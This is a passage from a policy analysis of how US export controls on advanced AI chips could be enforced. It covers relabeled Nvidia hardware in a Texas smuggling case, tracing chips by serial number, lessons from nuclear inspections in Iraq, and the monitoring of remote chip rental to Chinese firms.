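The Texas case shows how well relabeling can work. BIS had the hardware in its own storage, but its list of detained goods gives the part and model of 23 baseboards as unknown because their labels had been changed. Agents could presumably identify them by turning them on or asking Nvidia to examine them. Agents also got information from discarded paper. An invoice on one pallet, for 100 H200s, listed an Australian company as the buyer and Australia as the destination, and two bills of lading in the trash listed a retailer in Massachusetts.

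In another part of the same investigation, an employee of Yuan's company who was cooperating with the government removed the Nvidia labels from 85 A100s and gave them to agents. The agents followed the shipment to a warehouse in New Jersey, where it was described as a pallet of "contactor controllers," and detained it before it could leave for Taiwan. They could use the original labels to identify the chips despite the new stickers.

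A serial number most reliably traces a chip to its first sale, but it does not reveal which later owner diverted the chip. The server builder and the distributor can probably confirm their own transactions from records, but a reseller may claim to have sold the server to a company that no longer exists. Investigators then have to follow contracts and payments, as they would without a serial number, though they know where to start.

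Several serial numbers together can be more revealing than one. Suppose investigators collect 40 from advertisements in China, and 12 lead to a reseller that handled only 5 percent of the chips sold in the region. If chips from all resellers were equally likely to appear, about two would be expected to lead to that reseller, and the chance of 12 or more would be less than one in a million. Dishonest customers might have deceived the reseller, but BIS should visit it and its largest buyers before anyone else. One dealer may advertise many chips from the same crate, so the advertisements are not a random sample, and investigators should count each such group only once.

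BIS could make this routine by giving customs officers, journalists and researchers a place to submit serial numbers. It would only need to check each number against the makers' records and follow up when the chip should be somewhere else, and it would not have to tell the submitter who bought the chip. Chinese dealers would start hiding labels in photographs, but buyers want proof that a chip is genuine, so dealers who hid them might lose some sales.

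### Undeclared sites and the lesson from Iraq

Nuclear inspections in Iraq showed the limits of checking declared sites. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly inspected the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, much of it at the Tuwaitha complex near Baghdad, and found none missing. After the war, inspectors with far broader powers from the UN Security Council uncovered a large secret program to enrich uranium. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the earlier inspectors had no right to enter.

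Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency had accurately counted the nuclear material that Iraq declared, but they had little power to test whether the declaration was complete. In 1997 the agency adopted the Additional Protocol, an agreement that countries can sign to give inspectors more information, short-notice access to more buildings and permission to collect environmental samples.

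Chip inspectors would need similar powers, but some nuclear inspection methods would not work for chips. Enriching uranium leaves tiny particles that inspectors can pick up with a cloth, but a server removed from a room leaves no such trace. A large data center is easier to detect while it is running. The 1,250 servers at the example site in Malaysia would need about 18 megawatts, so utility contracts, building permits and satellite images of cooling equipment could help inspectors find a site that its owner had not declared.

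Small sites and storage rooms are much harder to find than large sites. The 85 A100s in the Texas investigation spent several days boxed in an ordinary office in Virginia, where they used no electricity, so a search of power records would not have found them. Inspectors can use the makers' sales records to establish that chips are missing from the declared sites, but they usually need a tip to learn where the chips went.

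Tips were important in several of these cases. The Singapore case began with an anonymous tip, and agents in the Texas case relied on a warehouse company's representative and an employee who agreed to help them. This supports CNAS's recommendation to pay whistleblowers. A reward of a few hundred thousand dollars would be small compared with the $30 million worth of equipment in the Texas case's warehouse. These cases do not show that most smuggling is discovered through tips, because a scheme that nobody reports is less likely to become a case.

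Inspectors also have far less access in China than they had in Iraq after the war. Even if satellite images and loan records showed that a data center in Shanghai held smuggled chips, BIS could not send someone to count them without China's consent. BIS could still act against the companies that sold or shipped them.

### Rented chips stay where they are

A Chinese company can use a chip without moving it by renting one in Malaysia and sending its work over the internet. The count, the attestation and the signal delay will all still be correct, and the company breaks no rules if the rental is legal.

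Renting can also be much cheaper than smuggling. Renting 1,000 chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $1.5 million a month, while buying them at $30,000 each would cost $30 million before any bribes or false papers. The renter can start within days if a provider has chips to spare. The main disadvantage is that the provider can end the service, for example if the US government orders it to. Nobody can shut off a smuggled server in China remotely unless its chips have a feature for that.

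The owner of the chips may be several steps removed from the company that uses them. CBS News found that some US companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold advanced chips to other companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). A lease can give control of the hardware to a company that was not part of the original sale. Leasing can also serve as a cover story. In the Texas case, an alleged conspirator suggested listing "computing power rental" on the compliance forms for the detained servers.

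Under the November 2026 limits on renting to China, inspectors need to know who uses the chips as well as where they are. A count can help if inspectors combine it with billing records. A provider with 10,000 chips has 7.3 million chip-hours in a 730-hour month. Suppose its invoices to named customers cover 4 million, but its electricity use suggests that the chips were busy nearly all the time. Inspectors should ask who used the other 3.3 million. The provider may have used them to train its own models or test new equipment, in which case its job logs should show it.

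The named customer may also be a front. A Chinese company could set up a subsidiary in Singapore, rent the chips in the subsidiary's name and pay through a local bank. Inspectors would have to find out who owns the subsidiary, who pays its bills and where its staff log in from. Connection records can help, but a user in Shanghai can route traffic through a server in Singapore, so payment and ownership records are probably the better place to start.
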